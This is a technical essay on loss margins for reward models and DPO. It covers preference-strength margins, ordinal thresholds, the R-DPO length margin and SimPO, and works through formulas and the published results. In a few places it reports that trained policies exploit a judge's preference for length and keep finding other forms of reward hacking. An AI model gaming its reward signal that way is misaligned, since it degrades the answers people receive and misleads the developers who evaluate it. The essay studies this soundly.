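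Multiplication also leaves the best gap in the 75 per cent example at ln 3 if both groups give the same grade. If the 75 per cent prefer A slightly (m = 1) and the 25 per cent prefer B strongly (m = 3), the groups carry equal weight and the best gap is zero. A minority with strong preferences can therefore offset a majority with slight ones, which may not be what the developer intends.

Papers use "margin" both when m is inside the sigmoid and when it scales the loss from outside. Wang and colleagues describe their scaled loss as placing "the margin term outside of the log-sigmoid function". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, call a scaled baseline "DPO-margin-gt-scaled". Anyone reproducing a result can tell which method a paper used by checking where m appears in the formula.

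### Estimating the margin

Many preference datasets do not record how strongly one answer was preferred, so several groups have tried to infer it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, shuffling the order of the data each time. They took the average score gap across the ten models as a pair's preference strength. For about a quarter of the pairs the average was negative, meaning that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, despite having been trained on the opposite label. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6 per cent of the 500 strongest validation pairs and on only 16.4 per cent of the 500 weakest, so the estimate carries information about label quality.

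The team then used this average as a margin. (Their printed formula puts it outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, presumably by mistake.) They recommend such a margin for nearly all preference data, but in their longer runs with the margin alone, accuracy on the original validation labels peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell. Accuracy on labels that GPT-4 had checked fluctuated widely. When they ran PPO without a KL penalty, the policy drifted from its starting point as abruptly as with the plain loss. Flipping or softening the suspect labels made both reward model training and PPO stable. The estimate of strength was therefore more useful for finding bad labels than for setting margins.

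DPO with an offset, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, takes the margin from scores that a reward model gives to the two answers. It subtracts the margin from the difference in implicit rewards:

loss = −log σ(Δ implicit reward − α f(chosen score − rejected score))

Here f is a scaling function and α is a weight. Chittepu and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which the margin is the score difference itself. They trained a small Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers already scored by language models. A larger reward model preferred the resulting model's answers to plain DPO's in 61.3 per cent of comparisons. A constant margin of 1 won 54.9 per cent and the scaled loss 53.7 per cent. NVIDIA's researchers found the reverse order for reward models. In NVIDIA's DPO runs, the plain, margin and scaled versions had length-controlled win rates of 40.4, 41.1 and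 41.0 per cent, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, so they were indistinguishable.

Chittepu and colleagues' own proposal does away with numerical scores. An annotator sees two preferences, say A over B and C over D, and judges which is the stronger. The score gap of the weaker one then serves as the margin for the stronger:

loss = −log σ(Δr of the stronger pair − Δr of the weaker pair)

Training treats the second term as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers also clip that term between zero and a maximum, because unbounded margins made training unstable.

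They built these comparisons in two ways. When they paired preferences at random, the policy beat plain DPO 62.4 per cent of the time, about the same as with the score difference. When they gave every preference an equal number of weaker partners, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 71 to 80 per cent, but the win rate was only 57.8 per cent. Replacing the strength judgements with uninformative ones did not reduce the gain in accuracy, so the gain probably comes from how the second method samples pairs. In a smaller experiment, with 5,000 preferences and strength judgements from GPT-4.1, the win rate was 62.2 per cent with random pairing and 56.9 per cent with the score difference.

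Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, reverse Llama 2's rule and give the largest margins to the pairs that are hardest to separate. For every chosen answer and every rejected answer in a batch, they compute a cost:

cost = γ · similarity in meaning + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(score difference))

The cost is high when two answers mean nearly the same and the model scores them alike. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total cost, supplies weights for these costs, and the margin is their weighted sum. Under the printed definitions, the weights over a batch of N pairs add up to one, so no margin can exceed 1/N, which is much smaller than Llama 2's margins unless the code rescales it.

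A two-billion-parameter model trained this way on 40,000 pairs averaged 74.1 on RewardBench, against 64.5 for the plain loss and 66.1 for a constant margin of 1. Li and colleagues took those two baselines from an earlier paper, so the comparison is less exact. In best-of-N tests with N up to 405, the score from a stronger reward model kept rising, while several rival methods levelled off or declined. PPO with their reward model averaged 58.6 on nine benchmarks, against 56.9 with an existing open reward model. Llama 2's developers gave near-equal pairs no margin, whereas APLOT gives them the most. Both papers report improvements, so the improvements may have little to do with matching score gaps to the strength of people's preferences.

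*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses an "act-adaptive" margin for reward models that judge role-play. The margin is the model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one, so it is larger when the chosen answer is already more probable under the model. An additional loss term preserves the model's ability to generate text. On one of the paper's two criteria, consistency with the character's background, agreement with human labels rose from 56.5 to 68.6 per cent. The starting figure was close to chance and the training sets held fewer than 5,000 pairs each, so a large gain was easier to achieve than on Meta's million comparisons.

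The printed formula for this margin sums log-probabilities over tokens, so each extra token lowers the total. Suppose the average token lowers it by 1. A chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than an equally natural rejected one then gets a margin of −50, which removes nearly all its influence on training, while one that is 50 tokens shorter gets a margin of +50. That would be a length margin with α = 1, a hundred times the 0.01 in the earlier example. The formula does not average over tokens, which would avoid most of this effect.

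### Learning the thresholds from the grades

In all the hand-set versions, the developer chooses how many points of reward separate "slightly better" from "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing in the data justifies these numbers, and that the resulting losses don't match any model of how people assign grades. The plain loss does match a model of how people choose, in which σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) are the probabilities of the two possible choices and add up to one. With a margin of 1 and equal scores, the corresponding terms are both 0.27, which leaves a probability of 0.46 that isn't assigned to any outcome.

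Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the line of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries (called thresholds and written ζ) together with the reward model. The probability that an annotator gives grade k is

P(grade k) = σ(ζ_(k+1) − Δr) − σ(ζ_k − Δr)

and the loss is minus its logarithm. In the version that worked best, the thresholds are symmetric, so that "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" mirror each other. A penalty on the size of the thresholds is necessary because otherwise the model can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all its scores and thresholds by a larger and larger number.

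A margin sets a minimum for the score gap but no maximum, so its loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas ordinal regression penalises a gap that is too wide for the pair's grade. Suppose the grade "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5. If the gap for a pair with this grade widens from 1 to 4, the ordinal loss rises from 1.41 to 3.07 because such a wide gap fits a stronger grade. The loss with a margin of 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.05.

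Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on two of NVIDIA's graded datasets and compared their loss with the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels, which replace each grade with a probability such as 0.95 or 0.75. The average scores on RewardBench were:

| Training data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordinal, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
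| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

The ordinal loss leads in three of the six rows above and in four of six on RM-Bench, though one of those four is doubtful because its hard, normal and easy scores average 64.3, not the listed 67.6. The scaled loss beats the margin in five of the six rows above but loses to it in four of six on RM-Bench. Neither table includes the plain loss, so we can't tell from them whether any of these methods improves on it enough to justify collecting grades.

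The ordinal loss predicts the grades themselves better. On 448 held-out pairs, its predictions were within one grade 72.5 per cent of the time, against 48.7 per cent for the margin loss with thresholds fitted afterwards.

In a separate comparison on RewardBench, the ordinal model made 282 errors, while the model trained with the plain loss made 433. The average score gap on these errors was 0.5 for the ordinal model and 3.8 for the other. The lower error count is good evidence for the ordinal model, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds also holds down the scale of the scores, which itself shrinks the gap.

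Most open reward models still ignore grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the plain Bradley–Terry loss as standard in models that output a single score, with much of the research going into better data and architectures. Lambert likewise observes that most developers keep only which answer won. One exception is NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which came out of the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments and uses the scaled loss. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead outputs a probability for each rating on an ordered scale, and training raises the probability that the chosen answer's rating is the higher one.

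### What a preference-strength margin does to length bias

These margins could plausibly make length bias worse. Suppose that in some dataset the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer when annotators call it slightly better (m = 1) and 60 tokens longer when they call it much better (m = 3). A reward model that gave 0.05 per token and ignored everything else would produce reward gaps of exactly 1 and 3. Under the plain loss, the gradient with respect to the gap would then have a magnitude of only 0.27 and 0.05 for these pairs, but with the margins it would still be 0.5 for both, so training would keep raising the reward for length. The scaled loss carries the same risk because it triples the weight of the pairs with the largest difference in length.

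The argument assumes that pairs with stronger preferences also have larger differences in length, which Meta and NVIDIA did not test in their comparisons. In other data, this relationship could be absent or even reversed. If annotators reserve "much better" for a correct answer over a wrong one of similar length, a margin directs training towards correctness. A developer with graded data can check this before training by calculating, for each grade, the average difference in length and the share of pairs in which the longer answer won. If both rise with the grade, the margin risks rewarding length.

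Estimated margins can also inherit a bias from the models that supply them. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models tend to prefer the longer answer when they are confident. Averaging ten models trained on the same pairs wouldn't remove a preference that all ten share, and the margin would be largest where length had made them confident. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University found that training loss fell quickly while validation loss rose on the tenth of their data with the strongest estimated preferences, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. APLOT's rule has a different problem, because it gives a large margin to answers that are close in meaning. If the chosen answer is a padded version of the rejected one, the pair gets a large margin even though length may be the main difference between them.

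Results from the trained policies are mixed. When Chittepu and colleagues used the score difference as a margin, answers averaged 1,915 characters, against 1,800 for plain DPO. On the smaller dataset, the averages were 1,518 and 1,455. The 61.3 per cent win rate was not adjusted for length, so part of it may come from longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rates were 12.4 and 11.7 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

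In NVIDIA's DPO runs, answers averaged 1,497 characters with the margin and 1,502 without. This is a weak test because the run with the margin used a β of 0.001. At that β, a margin of 3 corresponds to a difference of 3,000 in the log-probability ratios, which training is unlikely to reach, so the margin would have acted mostly as a mild reweighting of the pairs.

RM-Bench offers another indirect measure, since a model that ignored style would do equally well on its easy and hard comparisons. The reward models of Afsharrad and colleagues had the following gaps, in percentage points, between easy and hard accuracy:

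| Training data and base model | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 54.5 | 44.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 54.5 | 35.6 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 44.9 | 52.3 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 49.0 | 36.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 42.7 | 48.2 |

The margin has the larger gap in three of the six rows and the smaller gap in the other three. These figures mix length with Markdown, and without a plain-loss baseline they cannot show whether either method reduced or increased the bias. But every model in the table depends heavily on style, so neither method of using the grades removed the bias.

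## Using the length difference as a margin

Park and colleagues proposed the length margin for DPO, which has no separate reward model to correct before the policy is trained. Later papers call their method R-DPO, short for regularised DPO. Singhal and colleagues also found that DPO increased average answer length on their three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

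### From a charge on length to a term in the loss

The derivation starts by charging the policy α for every token. With |y| for the number of tokens in answer y, the objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

This is the ordinary objective with r − α|y| in place of r, so the best policy has the usual form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

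Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − α|y| − β log Z(x)

The left-hand side is the implicit reward, which is therefore the reward after the charge for length. Solving for r moves the charge to the other side and changes its sign:

r(x, y) = implicit reward + α|y| + β log Z(x)

Park and colleagues assume that annotators choose according to r, without any charge. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore applies to the difference in r between the two answers. Z(x) cancels because the answers share a prompt, which leaves

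loss = −log σ(Δ implicit reward + α(chosen length − rejected length))

In the notation for margins, m = −α(chosen length − rejected length).

The plus sign gives a chosen answer credit for being long, so the implicit reward has to account for less of the preference. One version of the paper prints the term with a minus sign, which would make the policy favour length more strongly. But the plus sign follows from the formula for the best policy and matches Park and colleagues' own description of the term's effect. *SimPO* (2024), a later paper that tests R-DPO, also prints the term with a plus.

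Suppose α is 0.01, the two answers have 300 and 200 tokens, and their implicit rewards are equal, as they are at the start of training. The gradient weight below is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the difference in implicit reward.

| | Value inside σ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Longer answer chosen | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Shorter answer chosen | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

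A preference for the shorter answer changes the policy 2.7 times as strongly as a preference for the longer one. Park and colleagues compare the term to a separate learning rate for each pair. This describes a single training step well, but the term also changes the gap at which training settles. If 75 per cent of annotators prefer the 300-token answer, the average loss is

average loss = −0.75 log σ(Δ + 1) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ − 1)

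The loss is lowest when σ(Δ + 1) = 0.75, which gives Δ = 1.10 − 1 = 0.10. The implicit reward therefore reflects only the part of the preference that the length term does not explain. A preference-strength margin of 1 widens the gap for the same split to 1.78, because it favours whichever answer the annotator picked. The length margin changes sign when the label changes, so the probabilities of the two choices still sum to 1.

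### What the margin removes

Suppose annotators' choices depend on the difference in quality, Δq, plus γ for every extra token:

P(chosen answer wins) = σ(Δq + γ(chosen length − rejected length))

A model trained with the margin fits these choices perfectly when the value inside its own sigmoid is the same. Solving for its reward difference gives

Δr = Δq + (γ − α)(chosen length − rejected length)

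The fitted reward is therefore quality plus (γ − α) times length. The length effect disappears only when α equals γ. A smaller α leaves some of it in place, and a larger α makes the model penalise length. The next table uses γ = 0.004 and compares two equally good answers, one 100 tokens longer than the other. The last column shows how the optimal policy changes the odds of the longer answer when β is 0.1.

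| α | Reward left per token | Extra reward for the longer answer | Its odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 55 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.006 | −0.002 | −0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | −0.006 | −0.6 | 0.0025 |

The training loss cannot show which row is right, because a perfectly fitted model reaches the same loss at every α by adjusting its reward to offset the margin. Accuracy on held-out pairs, measured without the margin, cannot show it either. The held-out labels contain the same length effect as the training labels, so accuracy favours an α of zero.

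Knowing γ is not enough to set α, because length can influence an annotator's choice for two reasons. Extra length may make the answer better, for example by adding a missing step, or the annotator may be biased towards longer answers. We can write γ = u + b, where u is the improvement in quality per token and b is the annotator's bias. A developer who wants to remove only the bias should set α to b, but the choices depend only on the sum u + b. If u is 0.004 and b is zero, every pair has the same choice probabilities as if u were zero and b were 0.004, yet the right α is zero in the first case and 0.004 in the second. Collecting more pairs improves the estimate of γ but gives no information about how much of it is u and how much is b.

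Separating u from b requires a different kind of evidence, such as answers rewritten to be longer while staying correct, or expert judgements of whether the added material is useful. Experiments by Hu and colleagues, in which people preferred detailed answers but the judge rejected repetitive ones, suggest that u is often positive. But u also varies with what the extra text contains. A necessary line in a proof and a repeated apology may have the same number of tokens, and a single α penalises both equally.

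### Subtracting the penalty afterwards

A developer can use the same margin to train an explicit reward model:

loss = −log σ(Δr + α(chosen length − rejected length))

If we define a new score s = r + α|y|, the loss with the margin is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss in s. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any score, s therefore matches the reward that training without a margin would find, up to a shift for each prompt. Since r = s − α|y|, the developer would get the same result by training normally and subtracting α times the length.

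Suppose an ordinary reward model gives 2.0 to a 300-token answer and 1.4 to a 200-token one. With α at 0.01, subtracting the length penalty changes the scores to −1.0 and −0.6, so the shorter answer leads by 0.4. Training with the margin would produce the same difference.

Subtracting the length penalty from the scores requires no retraining, so a developer can try many values of α on one set of scores. With an explicit reward model, a developer can also apply the penalty during reinforcement learning, including in GRPO. Correcting a finished DPO policy is harder. It would mean multiplying the probability of every possible answer by e^(−α|y|/β) and rescaling, but the model generates one token at a time, so the answer's length isn't known in advance. Putting the penalty in the loss avoids this problem. Lambert describes several kinds of margin as heavily used in direct alignment methods such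 as DPO.

In practice the two methods differ because a margin has less effect as the score gap grows, while subtraction removes α per token however wide the gap is. Most pairs have only one label, so the loss keeps falling as the model separates the two answers further. Once the score gap reaches 6, a margin of 1 in either direction leaves a gradient weight below 0.01, and the pair has almost no further effect on training.

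A margin also acts from the first step of training, when the model could otherwise learn to use length as a shortcut, and it may lead the model to rely on other features instead. Subtraction is applied after training, so it leaves the learned features unchanged. This is the best reason to expect more from a margin than from subtraction, but it depends on how neural networks learn and does not follow from the derivation.

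The margin also has a disadvantage with very long answers, because the model has to learn the length penalty from its training pairs. If no answer in those pairs exceeds 300 tokens, training doesn't determine how the model will score an answer of 2,000 tokens. Subtracting a length penalty from the score applies the same rate at any length.

DPO adds a complication because it ties the reward to a language model's probabilities. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO-type objectives can regularise the policy sub-optimally, and traces the problem to the step that rewrites the reward in terms of the policy. R-DPO's derivation uses the same step.

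### Tests on dialogues and summaries

Park and colleagues tested the margin on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on the Reddit TL;DR summaries. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and then trained it with DPO for one pass through the data at β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. For each setting, they sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 256 held-out prompts. GPT-4 compared each answer with the one annotators had preferred in the dataset.

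The margin brought average length much closer to that of the fine-tuned starting model, though answers remained slightly longer. At the same β, the win rate rose a little on dialogues and fell a little on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 answers, a 90 per cent confidence interval around a win rate near one half extends about five percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of quality.

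The larger gains come from comparing runs with similar answer lengths. Some runs with the margin and a low β produced answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with β at 0.5. Their win rates were significantly better, by close to 20 per cent on dialogues and 15 per cent on summaries. However, these runs differ in β as well as in the margin. A β of 0.5 keeps ordinary DPO near its starting point, which limits every kind of improvement as well as length. The result is still useful to a developer choosing between raising β and adding a margin to shorten answers, because the margin reduced quality less.

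The KL divergences fit this account. At matched length, the policies trained with the margin had moved significantly further from the reference policy, and across all runs KL and length were only weakly related. Limiting KL therefore doesn't control length precisely, and a policy can change a good deal without producing longer responses.

Park and colleagues also trained for two epochs on the dialogues with β at 0.1, evaluating the policy at intervals. Without the margin, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, but length and KL kept rising. With the margin, length hardly changed and the win rate rose steadily. By the end, the policy trained with the margin had a higher win rate, answers little more than half as long, and less than 40 per cent of the KL. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's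 preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features. Stopping ordinary DPO at its early peak would have narrowed the difference, and each method was run only once.

Reproducing these results requires some guesswork about the settings. Park and colleagues revised the paper in September 2024, a month after it appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL conference, but the revision still contains conflicting values:

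| Experiment | Stated in one place | Stated or implied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, α | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Matched-length runs, β | 0.05 and 0.01 | The values tested were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Two-epoch dialogue run, α | 0.1 | The main dialogue runs used at most 0.01 |

For the summaries, α values of 0.02 and 0.05 are more plausible, because the summaries average under 40 tokens and at an α of 0.5 a difference of 10 tokens would shift the value inside the sigmoid by 5. The interpretation of the two-epoch run also depends on its α. With α at 0.1, a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one would start with a gradient weight of 0.00005, against almost 1 for one that was 100 tokens shorter. The policy would then have learned almost entirely from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. With α at 0.01, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73, as in the earlier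 example.

A small extra test used Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, and the UltraFeedback dataset. It measured performance on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that a language model grades out of ten. With α at 0.05, the model scored 6.50, against 6.48 without the margin, and its answers averaged 269 tokens instead of 276. This α was five times the largest in the main dialogue runs but shortened answers by under 3 per cent, so a value that works on one model and dataset may not suit another.

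*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, is less favourable to the margin. The researchers trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries at seven values of β. As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues found with separate reward models. The same happened with the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the length margin. The margin improved the win rate after correction for length, but at low KL the ordinary model had the better uncorrected win rate. The researchers conclude that the margin does not relieve over-optimisation and might make it worse. Evidently, the policy can still find other forms of reward hacking when one is reduced. The experiment is better evidence on over-optimisation than the two-epoch run because it covers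 a wider range of KL, though it uses summaries instead of dialogues.

### The reward on the policy's own answers

Park and colleagues' most important result for an auditor is a length dependence that a check of the preference data alone would miss. For policies trained with β at 0.1 and several values of α, they calculated the implicit reward of the chosen and rejected answers in the preference data. It had little or no correlation with length, and with a strong margin the correlation was negative. But in answers that each policy had written itself, length explained between 30 and 46 per cent of the variance in reward (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68). This dependence appeared with and without the margin.

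The ideal derivation can fail badly outside the training data. In the dialogues, chosen answers are 3.9 tokens longer on average, and lengths have a standard deviation of about 74. When the effect of length is small, γ is roughly twice the average gap divided by the variance of the length difference. If the lengths of the two answers in a pair were unrelated, γ would be about 0.0007 per token. Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, which raises the estimate, but the correlation would have to exceed 0.9 for γ to reach 0.01. An α of 0.01 should therefore have overcorrected heavily and produced a policy that wrote shorter answers than its reference. The negative correlation under a strong margin on the preference data fits this prediction, but the policy's own answers were slightly longer than the reference's.

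Park and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation beyond the answers in the preference data. A margin changes how training treats the existing pairs but adds none at the lengths the policy later produces.

The figure of 30 to 46 per cent does not directly measure length bias. Some of the correlation would arise even if training had taught the policy nothing about length. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, each contributing β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. When the policy writes the answer, it tends to pick tokens that training has made more probable, so the average contribution is positive and the sum grows with length. Dataset answers came from other writers, so this does not apply to them. The regression also compares answers to different prompts, whose implicit rewards are not strictly comparable.

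A follow-up study by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that accumulation over tokens is only part of the explanation. They ran a similar regression on answers sampled from models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when the policy had stayed close to its reference (low KL). Accumulation alone would tend to make length explain less of the reward at low KL, because the average contribution of a token is then small compared with its random variation. The researchers hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move from its reference, relies more on simple features such as length.

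A reward model with a length margin needs to be tested on answers from the policy trained against it. Sampling several answers of different lengths to each prompt, and judging their quality separately, would avoid both comparing answers across prompts and mistaking length for quality.

### Later tests and the choice of α

*SimPO* compares R-DPO with ordinary DPO on four models, using UltraFeedback prompts. The two "base" models were trained on the dataset's existing answers. For the two "instruct" models, the researchers sampled five new answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, with and without length control, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions scored without length adjustment.

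| Model | Length-controlled, DPO → R-DPO | Raw, DPO → R-DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO → R-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 15.1 → 17.4 | 12.5 → 12.8 | 10.4 → 8.0 |
| Mistral instruct | 26.8 → 27.3 | 24.9 → 24.5 | 16.3 → 16.1 |
| Llama 3 base | 18.2 → 17.6 | 15.5 → 14.4 | 15.9 → 17.2 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 40.3 → 41.1 | 37.9 → 37.8 | 32.6 → 33.1 |

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so its figures have a sampling error of between one and two points. Only the length-controlled gain for the Mistral base model is clearly larger than that, and that model did worse on Arena-Hard. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R-DPO scored 3.6 points below DPO for the Mistral base model and 3.3 below for the instruct model, possibly because shorter solutions skip useful steps.

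The test may understate what a well-chosen margin can do. The researchers searched α values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and even at 0.05, a difference of 100 tokens shifts the value inside the sigmoid by 5. UltraFeedback also has little length imbalance to correct, according to *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

Chen and colleagues faced a much larger length imbalance, because they used a DPO-trained model to label its own answers. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and ranked them by implicit reward. They then ran another round of DPO with the highest-ranked answer as the chosen one and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one. The chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. Repeating this labelling over several rounds would lengthen answers further each time.

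They subtracted α times each answer's length from its implicit reward before ranking the answers, instead of adding a margin to the loss. They searched for the α that brought the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. With α at 0.023 per character, the difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. They also trained R-DPO, which uses the margin, on pairs ranked without the subtraction. The margin's α is per token, so its values are not comparable with those for subtraction.

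| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| Margin in the loss, α = 0.02 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 2,629 |
| Margin in the loss, α = 0.05 | 16.0% | 16.1% | 2,030 |
| Subtraction before labelling, α = 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| Subtraction before labelling, α = 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a stronger margin shortens answers but lowers their quality. The evidence for this is weak. Raising α from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered the raw win rate by three points, but the judge may favour length, and the length-controlled rate hardly changed. Subtracting before labelling has a clearer advantage, probably in part because the data are lopsided. A gap of 1,031 characters is around 230 tokens, so with α at 0.05 a typical pair would start with a gradient weight of about 0.00001. The margin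 therefore leaves most of the data with almost no influence. Subtraction instead selects different pairs, in which the chosen answer is often the shorter one, and all of them contribute to training.

Doubling α overcorrected for length, as the bottom row shows. It cut the average answer to 876 characters and more than halved the raw win rate. When half the training pairs came from the original UltraFeedback data, doubling α still lowered the length-controlled win rate from 19.0 to 14.9 per cent.

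Chen and colleagues' rule is easy to apply, but it is designed to leave no average difference in length, which is right only if longer answers are no better on average. Where length does improve answers, the rule removes some deserved reward along with the bias. In the earlier notation, it is designed to remove all of u + b, although only b is bias.

A developer can get a first estimate of that sum by fitting a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on the difference in length. If longer answers are better on average and annotators also overvalue length, the estimate is an upper limit for α in the ideal case. Values from zero to that limit are then worth testing on pairs where the better answer is longer and on pairs where it is shorter. Multiplying α by a typical length difference gives the typical margin. A margin near 1 reweights the pairs moderately, while one near 10 leaves many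 of them with almost no effect on training. The final choice of α has to depend on the trained policy's answers, since the dialogue experiments show that the policy can still write longer answers when the margin exceeds any length effect in the data. The correlation penalty in *ODIN* removes the need to set a per-token coefficient by hand.

α is harder to choose when training is repeated over several rounds, because the policy's answers change and a value that suits the first round may not suit the third. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that when a reward model labels new answers in each round, answers can become more verbose as their quality improves, and it adds a length penalty to limit this.

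The preference labels may not be the only source of length bias. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. If so, setting α to match the annotators' bias would not remove that sensitivity. The paper instead changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood. Models trained this way gave answers that were 10 to 40 per cent shorter, and their performance improved.

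## Length normalisation and target margins in direct preference optimisation

A length margin leaves DPO's implicit reward unchanged and adds a separate correction for length. Other methods change how tokens contribute to the implicit reward, or use margins that do not depend on length.

### Why the implicit reward depends on length

DPO's implicit reward is β times the sum of the per-token log ratios between the policy and the reference policy, so at the same average log ratio, a longer answer's reward is further from zero. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02. A 100-token answer then has a total log ratio of 2, and a 200-token answer has 4. The policy is about 7 times as likely as the reference to write the shorter answer and 55 times as likely to write the longer one. If the log ratio were −0.02 per token, the longer answer would have the lower reward.

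The derivation of DPO requires summing log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, because the answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. But the gradient for an answer is also a sum over its tokens, and *SimPO* argues that longer answers therefore get larger updates and can dominate training.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a different argument, based on the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The size of the derivative for the chosen answer, divided by that for the rejected one, is π(rejected)/π(chosen). A longer answer usually has a far lower probability, so the paper concludes that DPO strongly raises the probability of long chosen answers but does little for short ones. This doesn't follow, because a tiny probability also changes by only a tiny amount when the model's weights change, which cancels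 the large derivative. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size. The sum over tokens better explains DPO's sensitivity to length.

### SimPO's two parts

SimPO drops the reference policy, divides each answer's log-probability by its length and subtracts a target margin m:

loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen)/|chosen| − β log π(rejected)/|rejected| − m)

Preference optimisation without a reference policy needs some correction for length. Suppose a chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a rejected one has 100 tokens averaging −1.2. The totals are −200 and −120, so the chosen answer scores much lower even though its tokens are more probable on average. Training on totals would have to inflate the probabilities of long answers to reverse the order. In DPO, the reference policy also gives the longer answer a lower total log-probability,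 and subtracting the reference totals removes most of the difference.

*SimPO* tests each part by removing it. The table gives the two Mistral models' length-controlled win rates and average answer lengths (in characters) on AlpacaEval, and their win rates on Arena-Hard.

| | Base: controlled | Base: Arena-Hard | Base: length | Instruct: controlled | Instruct: Arena-Hard | Instruct: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
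| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 1,477 | 26.8 | 16.3 | 1,808 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 1,868 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 2,193 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 | 9.4 | 2,345 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 2,067 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 11.7 | – | 30.9 | 20.5 | – |

Averaging matters more than the margin. Without averaging, the models produced long, repetitive text, though the instruct model's AlpacaEval answers were slightly shorter. Removing the margin lowered the base model's score by 4.7 points and the instruct model's by 1.2, and the smaller drop is within the sampling error. The instruct model's tuned margin was only 0.3, compared with 1.6 for the base model, so removing it was a very small change.

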